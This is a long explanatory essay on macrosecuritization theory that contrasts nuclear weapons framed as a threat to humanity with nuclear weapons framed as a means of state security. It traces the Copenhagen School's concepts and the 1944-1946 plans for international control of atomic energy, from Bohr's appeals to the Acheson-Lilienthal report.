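# Nuclear weapons in macrosecuritization theory: the survival of humanity against the security of the state

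## Securitization and the question of whose survival is at stake

Macrosecuritization theory, a branch of International Relations, examines attempts to present a danger as a threat to something larger than a single state, up to humanity as a whole. Nuclear weapons are one of its main cases because people have described them since 1945 in two conflicting ways, as a danger to the human species and as a means of keeping a nation safe.

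Macrosecuritization theory grew out of the better-known theory of securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The founders of securitization theory are known as the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the name to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, whose best-known members were Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Wæver set out the idea of securitization in a 1995 chapter, and he, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it most fully in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

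### Security as an act of speech

Scholars of world politics long used "security" to mean a state's military capacity to defend itself against outside attack. During the 1980s, some wanted the word to also cover the environment, welfare, migration and the needs of individuals. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver thought they had kept two assumptions they should have questioned: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is better. He also thought the widening had no natural stopping point. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, had tied security to survival, development, freedom and identity, which would make nearly everything worth having a security question.

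Wæver started from what had made security a distinct subject. He defined a security problem as a development that can undercut the political order of a state and thereby "alter the premises for all other questions." A country that loses its independence no longer decides its own taxes or schools, so the threat to independence has to come first. He took this pattern from war. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had observed that the decision to fight is political, but that the fighting then follows its own logic, in which each side is driven to use everything it has. Wæver argued that the same logic can appear without armies, whenever somebody manages to turn an issue into a test of whether the state will survive.

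Wæver drew on J. L. Austin's philosophy of language to explain how issues become security matters. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* summarizes Austin's lectures, which pointed out that some utterances change the social reality they describe, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." Wæver treated "security" as an utterance of this kind. An official who uses it moves an issue into a special category and claims a right to use "whatever means are necessary" against it. The people who run a state can therefore use the word when it suits them, and Wæver reluctantly accepted that such self-serving use cannot easily be avoided.

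### Moves, audiences and success

The 1998 book added a second party, the *audience*. A *securitizing actor*, usually a political leader, declares that the survival of a *referent object* is in danger; this object may be a state, a nation or humanity. The declaration is only a *securitizing move* until the audience, meaning those whose acceptance the move needs, goes along with it. In the book's words, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Acceptance makes possible *extraordinary measures*, which are steps that ordinary law or politics would have blocked. LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay and the wider surveillance of citizens after 2001 as examples.

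A securitizing move can therefore fail, and much of the theory's usefulness comes from separating the attempt from the result. A speech about mortal danger is evidence of an attempt, but to show that it succeeded, a historian has to find evidence that the audience accepted it, which is difficult. In their review of the field, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka criticize the founders for never specifying what acceptance looks like. The 1998 book requires only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible to defend. Some researchers look for a change of policy instead, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has established how large a change is enough.

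There may also be several audiences, and they may disagree. The review cites Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair did not win over public opinion, but Parliament formally agreed, and the invasion went ahead. Roe therefore distinguishes moral support from formal support. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act, which in Blair's case was Parliament.

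The Copenhagen School named three "facilitating conditions" that help a securitizing move succeed. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, lists them as the form of the act, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat.

- The form is a kind of plot. As LibreTexts describes it, the speaker announces a point of no return, after which nothing else will matter, and then offers a way out.
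- Position matters because audiences do not grant everybody the standing to declare an emergency. Wæver went so far as to write that only elites, speaking with an institutional voice, articulate security at all. A defence minister has this standing by virtue of the office; a physicist with the same facts may not.
- Resonance comes from memory. A warning of surprise attack carries further in a country that has suffered one.

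McDonald objects that these conditions, like the audience, are so underdeveloped that they end up outside the theory. Researchers can use the list to decide where to look, but it doesn't explain why one description of a danger takes hold in a given society while another fades. This is a serious gap for anyone asking why describing the bomb as national protection fared better than describing it as a common peril, and later writers have had to fill it with explanations from elsewhere.

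The trouble with audiences comes from a disagreement about what kind of act a securitizing move is. Austin distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. Saying "security" may be like promising, which the right speaker in the right setting does just by speaking, or like persuading, which depends on how people respond. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a field still split between "philosophical" and "sociological" readings, and places himself with Wæver in the philosophical camp, though he wants it to take context seriously. Balzacq (2005) had argued against that camp that speech act theory is too little help in understanding security practices in "real situations". The persuasive reading is more useful for a history in which two descriptions of the same weapon competed for support, because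 both sides made their speeches and the speeches alone cannot explain the outcome.

*Desecuritization*, the reverse process, moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. Wæver generally preferred it, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" His main example is détente, the easing of relations between the Western and Soviet blocs in the 1970s and 1980s. The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the state. Western advocates of détente, including Willy Brandt of West Germany, tried to remove this excuse for emergency rule by reassuring those governments that they would survive. Wæver reads the regimes' collapse in 1989 as a securitizing move that failed on the speaker's side, because the elites had lost confidence in their own story and nobody was willing to call for order.

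### One arsenal described twice

Suppose two hostile countries each have a thousand nuclear warheads. In the first country, the defence minister tells parliament that the enemy's warheads could destroy the nation in an afternoon, and that once the enemy pulls ahead, the country will be unable to recover. She says it must build more missiles, keep the details secret and fund them before anything else. A week later, a scientist from the same country tells an international conference that all two thousand warheads are a danger to everyone alive. He says that a war, or an accident that started one, could end civilization, and that both countries should give up their weapons under common inspection.

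Neither speaker has misreported the number of warheads. Yet almost everything else differs:

| | The minister's description | The scientist's description |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The nation | Humankind |
| Source of the threat | The rival state | The weapons, whoever owns them |
| The country's own warheads | Part of the remedy | Part of the threat |
| Remedy | National strength | Joint restraint |
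| Consent needed from | The country's own parliament | Both governments, and in time every nuclear power |

The minister has used a *state-centred framing* and the scientist a *humanity-centred framing*. The two conflict in the third row of the table, because a government that follows the minister builds the weapons the scientist wants to abolish. It therefore cannot simply combine the two remedies, even though a citizen might reasonably fear both the enemy and the war. Changing the referent object also changes who counts as the enemy. The minister names another state, while the scientist either names no enemy or treats the two thousand weapons themselves as the enemy, including the half guarded by his own country's soldiers.

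Both speakers also ask for extraordinary measures. The minister's request fits the familiar idea of emergency measures, such as secret budgets and conscription. Letting foreign inspectors into a weapons plant, or handing the plant to an international body, would break with normal politics at least as sharply. The scientist is asking his government to suspend the closely guarded rule that each state decides for itself how to defend its territory.

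### A constructed threat can be a real one

When securitization scholars say that threats are "constructed", they mean that speakers and audiences construct the threats' political standing, which includes whether they count as a matter of survival, for whom, and what that permits. They don't mean that the threats are imaginary. A warhead will destroy a city whatever anyone has said about it. British and Russian warheads could do the same physical damage to New York, but an American president who asked Congress for emergency powers against Britain would not get them.

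An issue can be treated as a greater or lesser security threat than it actually is. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open with George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction. The securitization succeeded even though the weapons did not exist. They compare this case with global warming, to which states have reacted very differently although the physical process is common to all. In neither case could an observer have inferred the politics from the material facts.

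The facts still matter. Wæver noted that a government facing an invading army needs adequate military strength as well as the right words. He also wrote that environmental dangers are no less serious for being unintended, though he doubted that "security" was a good label for them. An essay at E-International Relations adds that the social character of threats does not make everything easy to securitize, since the actor still has to present the case and win agreement. Scholars disagree about whether they should go further and judge which threats deserve to be securitized.

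### Why states find audiences more easily than humanity

Buzan's earlier book *People, States and Fear* (1983) had organized the subject by three levels: the individual, the state and the international system. In the terms he and Wæver later settled on, the *middle level* consists of states and comparable groups such as nations, and the *system level* is humanity or the world as a whole. In a 1995 chapter, Wæver pictured the levels as an hourglass with the state at its narrow waist. Events at the individual and global levels both affect security, but only through the state. As concepts, he wrote, "neither individual security nor international security exist." He meant that national security has a literature, a tradition and established practices, and that people who speak of the security of anything else are borrowing from these.

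Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, give two practical reasons why the school expects securitization to be most common at the middle level: states and similar groups can easily construct one another as threats, and it is difficult to find an audience for claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole system.

Wæver's remarks on the environment help to explain the first reason. He understood security as having developed around contests of will, in which one party tries to impose itself and another resists. A rival state fits this model, but pollution does not because nobody intends it as an attack. By the same reasoning, a nuclear war that neither side wanted fits badly too. The idea of an enabling audience clarifies the second reason. The minister in the example knows whose votes she needs, but the scientist speaks for humankind, which has no parliament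 to give him a mandate. He has to persuade governments one at a time, and each answers to a domestic audience that has already heard from its own minister.

The difference between the 1995 and 2009 versions matters for the nuclear case. If the concept of security refers to the state, then a speaker who invokes the security of humanity is stretching the word and is almost bound, by definition, to fail. If such speakers merely have trouble finding an audience, they might sometimes find one, and the historical record can show when. Nuclear weapons also fit the stricter version poorly. Wæver's own test of a security problem was whether it decides if the state "is to be or not to be", and a general nuclear war would decide that for many states at once. Concern for its own state's survival therefore gives a government the same reason to listen to the scientist as to the minister.

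Buzan and Wæver wrote the 2009 article because they had come to suspect that more securitization took place above the middle level than their school had recognized. They called this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on a scale above the single state.

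## Macrosecuritization and the place of the bomb in it

Many objects of loyalty, including alliances, religions, civilizations and ideological camps, are larger than a state but smaller than humanity, so they fall between the middle level and the system level. Dalaqua (2013) explains in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, an article on the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, that Buzan and Wæver were led to study this gap by the American "Global War on Terrorism" after the attacks of September 2001 and by the growing prominence of the international environmental movement. They admitted that their earlier work had leaned towards "an egotistical model of security", in which states look after themselves. They thought this model was usually realistic, but it could not account for periods when a single international danger dominated security policy almost everywhere.

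### How a large threat organizes smaller ones

Their definition requires a macrosecuritization to have a referent object larger than a state and to "aim to incorporate and coordinate multiple lower level securitisations". A warning that an asteroid may strike the Earth meets only the first condition, unless the people who give it also want governments to organize other security policies around the asteroid. Hobson (2023) notes in *Existential security* that only some macrosecuritizations potentially frame the planet or the whole of humanity as the referent object. Others concern a bloc of states or a way of life.

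In *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), Vuori explains how a smaller securitization comes to depend on a larger one. Security officials often link issues *horizontally*, so that unease about terrorism, for example, spreads to migration without anyone arguing that migrants are terrorists. A macrosecuritization links them *vertically*. A government presents a local opponent as the local branch of a worldwide enemy, which makes the opponent seem more important and gives foreign powers a reason to help the government.

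Such links can fail, and Vuori cites Bubandt's research on Indonesia as an example. The Cold War campaign against socialism fitted an existing Indonesian vocabulary about "bad elements" that threatened society. After President Suharto fell, the war on terror did not take hold in the same way, even though its supporters also put it in local terms. Even a powerful state still has to persuade a local audience to accept the larger story.

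Buzan and Wæver call the whole pattern of securitizations that refer to and shape one another a *security constellation*. A footnote in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* traces the idea to the sociologist Norbert Elias, who used the word "figuration" for webs of interdependent people. The Copenhagen School's older and better-known concept is the *regional security complex*, a group of neighbouring states whose security problems are so entangled that none can handle its own separately. A constellation is wider because it can include distant powers, global issues and groups that are not states.

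The Arctic is a good example. Wæver (2017), in *Afterword*, describes several layers of security there:

- Nuclear deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, ties the region to the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. American radars stand at Thule in Greenland, and Russia relies increasingly on submarines in Arctic waters.
- Climate change has given Indigenous organizations a stronger voice abroad. It also feeds speculation about a military scramble for newly accessible sea lanes and minerals.
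- Greenland is moving towards full statehood. Its government can argue for exemption from cuts in emissions, as developing countries do, while others call on it to defend communities that the warming endangers.

Wæver compares the military layer to a background film that everybody glances at now and then but that doesn't drive events. He adds that a securitization can matter before anyone attempts it, because governments adjust their behaviour to avoid provoking one. No single threat organizes this constellation, whereas during the Cold War one conflict gave most of the others their meaning. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritization" to describe that kind of dominance.

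### Four kinds of universal claim

A securitizing actor who wants support in many countries needs an argument that applies in all of them. Buzan and Wæver therefore connect macrosecuritizations with *universalisms*, meaning beliefs that claim to hold for everyone. They distinguish four kinds, which Vuori illustrates as follows:

- *Inclusive universalism* offers a way of life that is supposedly best for all human beings and open to all of them. Marxism and Christianity are examples.
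- *Exclusive universalism* claims superior rights for one group over everybody else, as Nazism did, and the pan-Asian doctrine of imperial Japan.
- *Existing order universalism* defends international institutions that claim universal validity, such as the sovereignty of states, against those who would undermine them.
- *Physical threat universalism* appeals to a danger to humanity or the planet itself, such as nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic.

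An ideology's content affects how united its followers are. According to another footnote in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, liberal democracies readily recognize one another as similar. Fascist states do not, because each exalts its own nation, and a communist state tends to consider itself the only true representative of communism. The split between China and the Soviet Union fits this observation, since their shared ideology was itself a source of conflict.

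Arguments from physical danger avoid such quarrels. A communist and a capitalist can agree that a nuclear war would kill them both without agreeing on anything else, so in principle this kind of claim has the largest audience of the four. But Dalaqua argues that universal beliefs also help securitizing actors by giving people a shared identity, which makes them more likely to see the same things as threats. Arguments from physical danger are weaker in this respect, because being mortal gives people much less of a shared identity than Marxism gave its followers through a party, a history and an enemy.

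### Measuring scale, comprehensiveness and acceptance

Buzan and Wæver compare macrosecuritizations on three scales. The first is the level of the referent object, which runs from the individual through groups, states and civilizations up to the globe. The second is comprehensiveness, or how many areas of life the claim covers. The Copenhagen School divides security into military, political, economic, societal and environmental *sectors*, and a macrosecuritization may cover a niche, part of this range or most of it. The third is acceptance, or how much support the claim wins from the relevant audiences. Buzan and Wæver concede in their notes that nobody can strictly measure these things, but they hold that careful reasoning can still place a case meaningfully on each scale.

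The 1998 book made the audience's consent a condition of securitization. Buzan and Wæver departed from this in 2009, when they wrote that the degree of success does not settle "whether something is a macrosecuritisation or not, but whether it is a powerful one". If a peace movement asks governments to abolish nuclear weapons and they refuse, it has made a failed securitizing move by the 1998 rule, but it may have produced a weak macrosecuritization by the 2009 rule.

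Like the 1998 book, the article sets no firm standard for success. Dalaqua objects that it leaves the analyst to judge a macrosecuritization's power indirectly, from its effect on the constellation around it. This risks circularity, because an analyst who infers that a macrosecuritization is powerful from the fact that other securitizations have aligned with it cannot also use its power to explain the alignment. The three scales can describe the rise of one framing over another but cannot explain it.

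Vuori counts four macrosecuritizations that Buzan and Wæver proposed. They fit the scheme roughly like this:

| | Cold War | Fear of nuclear annihilation | War on terror | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Each bloc and the way of life it offered the world | Humankind | The international order, or "civilization" | Humankind and the planet |
| Kind of universalism | Inclusive, on both sides | Physical threat | Mainly existing order | Physical threat |
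| Comprehensiveness | Most sectors | Several, including war and the environment | Several, including war, policing and migration | Most sectors |
| Acceptance | Very wide | A durable minority | Wide for the threat, narrower for the wars | Wide for the danger, limited for emergency measures |

As the title of *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?* (Buzan, 2006) suggests, the war on terror was the candidate to succeed the Cold War. Vuori argues that the United States needed a macrosecuritization because it was the strongest power but could not dominate the world alone. It persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies that terrorism was a global threat. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went badly, and revelations of torture and surveillance damaged the United States' reputation among its allies. An audience can accept that a threat exists but still reject, or come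 to regret, the securitizing actor's response to it.

The adversary in such a contest may also adopt the other side's language. Buzan and Wæver note that President Bush called the campaign a "crusade" once, soon after the September 11 attacks, and then backed away from the word. Osama bin Laden cited the remark at least five times.

Of the cases in the table, climate change is the most similar to the bomb, with the same kind of referent object. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, argue that the planetary threat has shaped how people see the ice sheet, as a danger both to distant coasts and to itself. Yet Vuori finds that for a long time governments *macropoliticized* climate change, meaning they kept it high on the international agenda without treating it as an emergency. The language has since become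 more apocalyptic, but most of the proposed measures still belong to ordinary politics.

The climate threat can also be framed around the state. The University of Sydney's *How should world leaders protect us* (2020) reports a lecture in which Wæver quoted the argument that climate change is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He then described military experts' view that mass migration by climate refugees could cause war. These experts recast a danger to everybody as a danger from other people, which is the kind armies exist to meet.

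### A paradigm of what?

"The nuclear age" can refer to the Cold War or to the fear that nuclear weapons would end civilization. These are standard examples of two different kinds of macrosecuritization.

The Cold War is the model of a macrosecuritization that organized world politics, although strictly speaking it was a pair of them. Each side presented its own system as the best one for all humanity and the other system as the obstacle, so both made universal claims even though the enemy was part of humanity. Local conflicts became fronts in the struggle between East and West. As Vuori recounts, this struggle overlaid Asia's own security problems, and its effects are still visible in the region's alliances. Buzan and Wæver describe the end of the Cold War as "a massive act of macrodesecuritisation", meaning desecuritization on the same scale. The constellation the two sides had built disappeared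 when they stopped treating each other as mortal threats.

The fear of nuclear annihilation is the model case of a macrosecuritization that took all humanity as its referent object and could not compete. In Buzan and Wæver's account, its main carriers were "oppositional civil society groups". The movement ranks high on comprehensiveness because these groups connected several worries, including environmental damage from nuclear tests and the risk of war between the superpowers. Dalaqua considers it an important change that Buzan and Wæver recognize these groups as securitizing actors. In earlier books, they had discussed the securitization of nuclear weapons only where governments were the speakers and the danger was that a particular country might acquire the bomb.

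The Cold War could turn fear of the bomb into support for Cold War policies because a powerful macrosecuritization can "operate as the interpretive framework for other securitisations", as Buzan and Wæver put it. An American who feared dying in a nuclear war might have concluded that both arsenals had to go. But if she accepted the Cold War interpretation, that the danger came from Soviet missiles and the government that controlled them, more fear of nuclear war gave her more reason to want a strong American arsenal. A Soviet citizen who feared American missiles could conclude in the same way that the Soviet Union needed a strong arsenal.

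The same framework affected proposals for joint restraint. Vuori observes that people who make global security claims often don't say whose interests they serve, and that such claims can lend moral weight to narrow interests. A government in the middle of a worldwide struggle therefore had grounds to ask which side would gain from any disarmament plan, but in doing so it judged a proposal made on behalf of humanity by its effect on the nation.

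It was much harder for the fear of annihilation to absorb the Cold War than the reverse, because both governments would have had to treat their rivalry as a minor part of a larger common problem, and at about the same time. Each also had institutions that responded to national threats. Vuori points out that most states' laws give officials new powers when a national emergency is declared. Declaring a global emergency usually gives nobody comparable powers, and nobody was authorized to declare one on humanity's behalf.

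### Whether the article says that the Cold War absorbed the bomb

Buzan and Wæver's own view is more modest. They write that the securitization of nuclear weapons aimed at universality but was "much less widely held" than the dominant pattern of the Cold War, and they call it a "durable and in some ways influential minority macrosecuritisation". A minority view can survive beside the majority view without becoming part of it, so this ranking does not imply that the Cold War absorbed the fear of the bomb. That claim is an inference from their definition, and the evidence for it is mixed.

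The best support comes from non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Dalaqua considers the movement relatively successful here, because governments came to treat the spread of the bomb as a threat and set up the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control to contain it. Buzan and Wæver attribute part of this success to a genuine fear that more nuclear states would make nuclear war more likely, but they add that non-proliferation strongly appealed to the two superpowers, which wanted to keep their privileged status. The rivals thus accepted the part of the humanity-centred programme that suited them, but the movement did not persuade the governments it needed to support disarmament, which would have taken that status away from the superpowers.

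The way the article handles the subject also offers some support. In an earlier thesis, also called *Securing our Survival (SOS)* (2011), Dalaqua remarks that Buzan and Wæver discuss the anti-nuclear case only briefly and always within the constellation of the Cold War. They may have had little room for it, but this treatment suggests that they found it difficult to describe the fear of the bomb apart from the Cold War rivalry.

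The end of the Cold War provides a rough test. If the fear of annihilation had been an independent macrosecuritization held down by a stronger one, it should have grown once the stronger one was gone. According to Dalaqua, it instead faded in the optimism of the early 1990s, and the movement lost much of its power to mobilize people, although the nuclear states kept their weapons and their doctrines of deterrence. Much of the public seems to have feared a war between the superpowers more than the existence of the weapons. But activists continued to campaign for abolition and to describe the bomb as a threat to all humanity, whoever owned it, so the Cold War had never fully absorbed their version of the danger.

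The Cold War probably absorbed much of the public's fear and one part of the movement's programme, while the movement itself remained a separate and weaker competitor. The term "minority macrosecuritization" describes the movement well, but it doesn't cover the Cold War's absorption of public fear.

### How states align themselves

Buzan and Wæver describe macrosecuritizations as large structures that contain smaller ones. Vuori considers how a government can respond to one. It can *adopt* the claim and translate it into its own policies, or try to *transform* it into something with different consequences. It can also *macropoliticize* the issue, as many governments did with climate change, or *macrodesecuritize* it by trying to take it off the agenda.

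Each response has drawbacks. A government takes a side whether it accepts or rejects a universal claim. Even if it agrees only that the threat is real and wants no part in the leading state's policies, the claim usually influences its own. The state that launches a macrosecuritization risks even more. Vuori calls this a bid for the position of a major power, which can burden the state heavily whether it succeeds or fails.

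He tests the idea on China, which responded differently to each of the four cases. It took part in the Cold War and reinforced it, then upset its premises by breaking with the Soviet Union. Since the Cold War ended, Chinese leaders have criticized what they call a "Cold War mentality", partly to keep other major powers from treating China as a threat. They have macropoliticized climate change. They also oppose nuclear weapons, but do not base that opposition on the weapons' danger to humanity's survival.

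China adopted the war on terror almost at once. Its government had long described unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism, and in September 2001 it began to call the same unrest terrorism. Vuori considers the early phase opportunistic, but the terrorism label became more important in the following decade, as the government's measures in Xinjiang escalated to internment camps. The American macrosecuritization made it easier for China, which had no part in designing it, to justify what it wanted to do at home.

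The Xinjiang case helps explain why some macrosecuritizations spread more easily than others. A government that joined the Cold War or the war on terror could gain allies and present its domestic opponents as agents of a worldwide enemy. The anti-nuclear movement offered nuclear-armed governments few such benefits. As Vuori notes, those who described the bomb as a threat to humanity proposed that states solve the problem by surrendering some sovereignty, so a government that fully adopted their claim would have had to give up power.

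Vuori's list of responses also allows a more exact description of non-proliferation. The superpowers transformed the claim that nuclear weapons endangered humanity, rather than adopting it or trying to remove it from the agenda. The movement had defined the threat as the weapons themselves, whoever owned them. Governments accepted a version in which the threat was the possibility that more countries would get them, which left the largest arsenals in the world outside the definition.

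## The bomb as a threat to humanity: the attempt at international control, 1944 to 1946

Between 1944 and 1946, before governments narrowed the nuclear danger to the spread of weapons, scientists, American policymakers and eventually the United Nations discussed placing the bomb and the industry needed to make it under international control. This was the first serious attempt to act on the humanity-centred framing. In that framing, humankind is the referent object, nuclear weapons and nuclear war are the threat, and the remedy is for states, including the speaker's own, to share control of the technology or accept limits on their sovereignty.

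Nathan Sears, an International Relations scholar who applied macrosecuritization theory to the bomb, used the term "humanity securitization" for framing it as a threat to humanity. Politicians can express fear for humankind without acting on it. A president can warn that civilization is at stake and then order more bombs, as opponents of the framing would. Sharing control of the bomb is harder to fake, so the most revealing part of each proposal from 1944 to 1946 is what its sponsor's own country would have had to give up, and when.

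### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the secret American and British bomb project when he reached England. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he warned that the new weapons could change relations between states and lead them to compete. He developed the point in a memorandum for Roosevelt in July 1944 and later published long extracts from it in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

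Bohr wrote that the United States would soon hold an enormous advantage, but that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it. The advantage would probably also be short-lived. Building the bomb had taken less effort than anyone expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the material it needed, so other industrial countries could follow. To prevent a secret arms race, governments would have to open their factories and military preparations to one another. Bohr recognized that none would do so without a guarantee of common security in return.

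He wanted the Western allies to approach the Soviet Union early, while they were still fighting on the same side. He thought the allies could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each was ready to concede. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he added that a late approach would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. He also outlined some means of control, including international supervision of every major industrial and military enterprise and a standing committee of experts. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the first memorandum had given no specifics on stages, verification or what would happen to existing weapons and plants.

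Bohr's proposal contains every part of the humanity-centred framing, but he held no political office, and secrecy kept him from appealing to the public, so his only audience was Roosevelt and Churchill. He left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression. In September, however, the two leaders agreed a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the project. In it they rejected informing the world with a view to an international agreement, wrote that they might use the bomb against Japan, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

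Secrecy limited discussion even at the top of American public life. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Roosevelt told a small meeting that month about a visit from Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter, who was very worried about the project's future after the war. Roosevelt had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter meant. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, shared some of the worry. He and his colleague James Conant advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended international inspection and the free exchange of scientific information, but wanted to keep military and manufacturing details secret.

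### The Franck Report

The next warning came from scientists who were building the bomb. In June 1945, a seven-member committee at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago sent Stimson a report. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, and Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg were among its members. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) presented them as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger to their own country and all others, unknown to the rest of mankind.

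Much of the Franck Report argues that the United States could not protect itself alone. Secrecy would fail because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and the Soviets could repeat the American work within a few years. Cornering the uranium supply would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, would probably find its own. A larger arsenal wouldn't prevent a surprise attack, since an outgunned enemy might be more tempted to strike first. The committee calculated that within about ten years an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy the industry and most of the people in an area of 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, Americans would have to disperse their cities and factories so that no area of that size was worth attacking.

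An agreement would require "readiness to sacrifice the necessary fraction of one's own sovereignty". Franck's committee suggested two ways of running it:

- Ration uranium ore, with resident international agents at the mines, so that no country had enough to make explosives. This would be simple, but it would also rule out nuclear power.
- Allow unlimited production and keep an account of every pound of uranium mined. Producers might also have to dilute the purified material to make it useless for weapons.

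The committee insisted on real controls in either case, because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures.

On the immediate question of Japan, the scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. For readers who thought control was hopeless, they added that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its head start.

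The two arguments belong to different framings, because the case for a demonstration was meant to stop the race while delay would have helped one country win it. Franck's committee could use both because they led to the same advice, and perhaps because it was writing to an official whose job was to defend the United States. Neither had any visible effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that it is unclear how much the Truman administration discussed the report. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired and which handled policy on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan without warning.

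### Stimson's proposal to stop making bombs

Three months later Stimson himself proposed a bargain with Moscow. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued on 11 September that the bomb was too revolutionary for the old custom of secrecy and national military superiority. In July he had advised Truman to go slowly in sharing anything with the Soviet Union until it put constitutional guarantees of liberty into effect. He now believed the Soviets would resent any such demand and that the delay would drive them into a desperate, secret arms race.

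Stimson wanted the United States, after talking to Britain, to make the Soviet Union a direct offer. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the other two did the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if all three promised never to use one without the agreement of the others. The three countries might also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners by the time they succeeded. He wanted a bargain capable of "saving civilization not for five or for twenty years, but forever."

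No later American plan included such an early halt to US production. Stimson's proposal had a much narrower membership, with three governments deciding on behalf of humankind, the referent object. France and China would join later, and the United Nations last, because he expected a conference with many small countries to produce loose debates that the Soviets would ignore.

Truman's cabinet discussed the question on 21 September. Patterson fully backed Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy, describes Stimson and the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, as the two poles of an uncertain and divided policy. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Stimson's approaching retirement may have made it easier for him to propose something idealistic, since he risked little by doing so. Byrnes softened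 later in the autumn, after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

The government eventually took the issue to the United Nations. On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that the bomb had given mankind unprecedented means of destruction, that no adequate military defence existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly. In December Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly approved it in January 1946. The three heads of government who signed the November declaration had described the danger much as Bohr had, but they had not yet accepted a remedy.

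### How the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme would have worked

Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the negotiations. The committee gave the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. They presented *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March after about seven weeks of work. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

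The consultants didn't believe that inspectors could enforce a ban while each country ran its own atomic industry. They proposed dividing atomic work into "dangerous" activities, which could lead to a bomb, and "safe" ones. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and operate everything dangerous, from the uranium and thorium mines to the plants that produced bomb material. Countries and companies could continue with safe research and run power stations under the Authority's licence and inspection. The Authority would supply those stations with "denatured" fuel, supposedly useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is technically impossible, though people believed in it then, so the line between safe and dangerous activities was weaker than the consultants thought.

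International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognize. If only the Authority could operate uranium plants, any national plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, whereas under a treaty that allowed national plants, an inspector who found one would have to work out what its owners intended. Ownership would also have kept the Authority's staff technically competent. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that the consultants wanted the Authority at the forefront of atomic research, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognize new threats.

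The Authority would spread its plants among several countries to create a "strategic balance", so that no single state would have all the facilities on its territory if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants were asking governments that still feared one another to join, so they included some protection for each state in a plan meant to protect everyone.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and property in stages:

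1. During the negotiations, it would disclose enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.
2. When governments established the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When the Authority was ready to take over industrial production, it would receive the technical know-how.
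4. Information on building the bomb itself would come last, when the Authority took charge of research on explosives.

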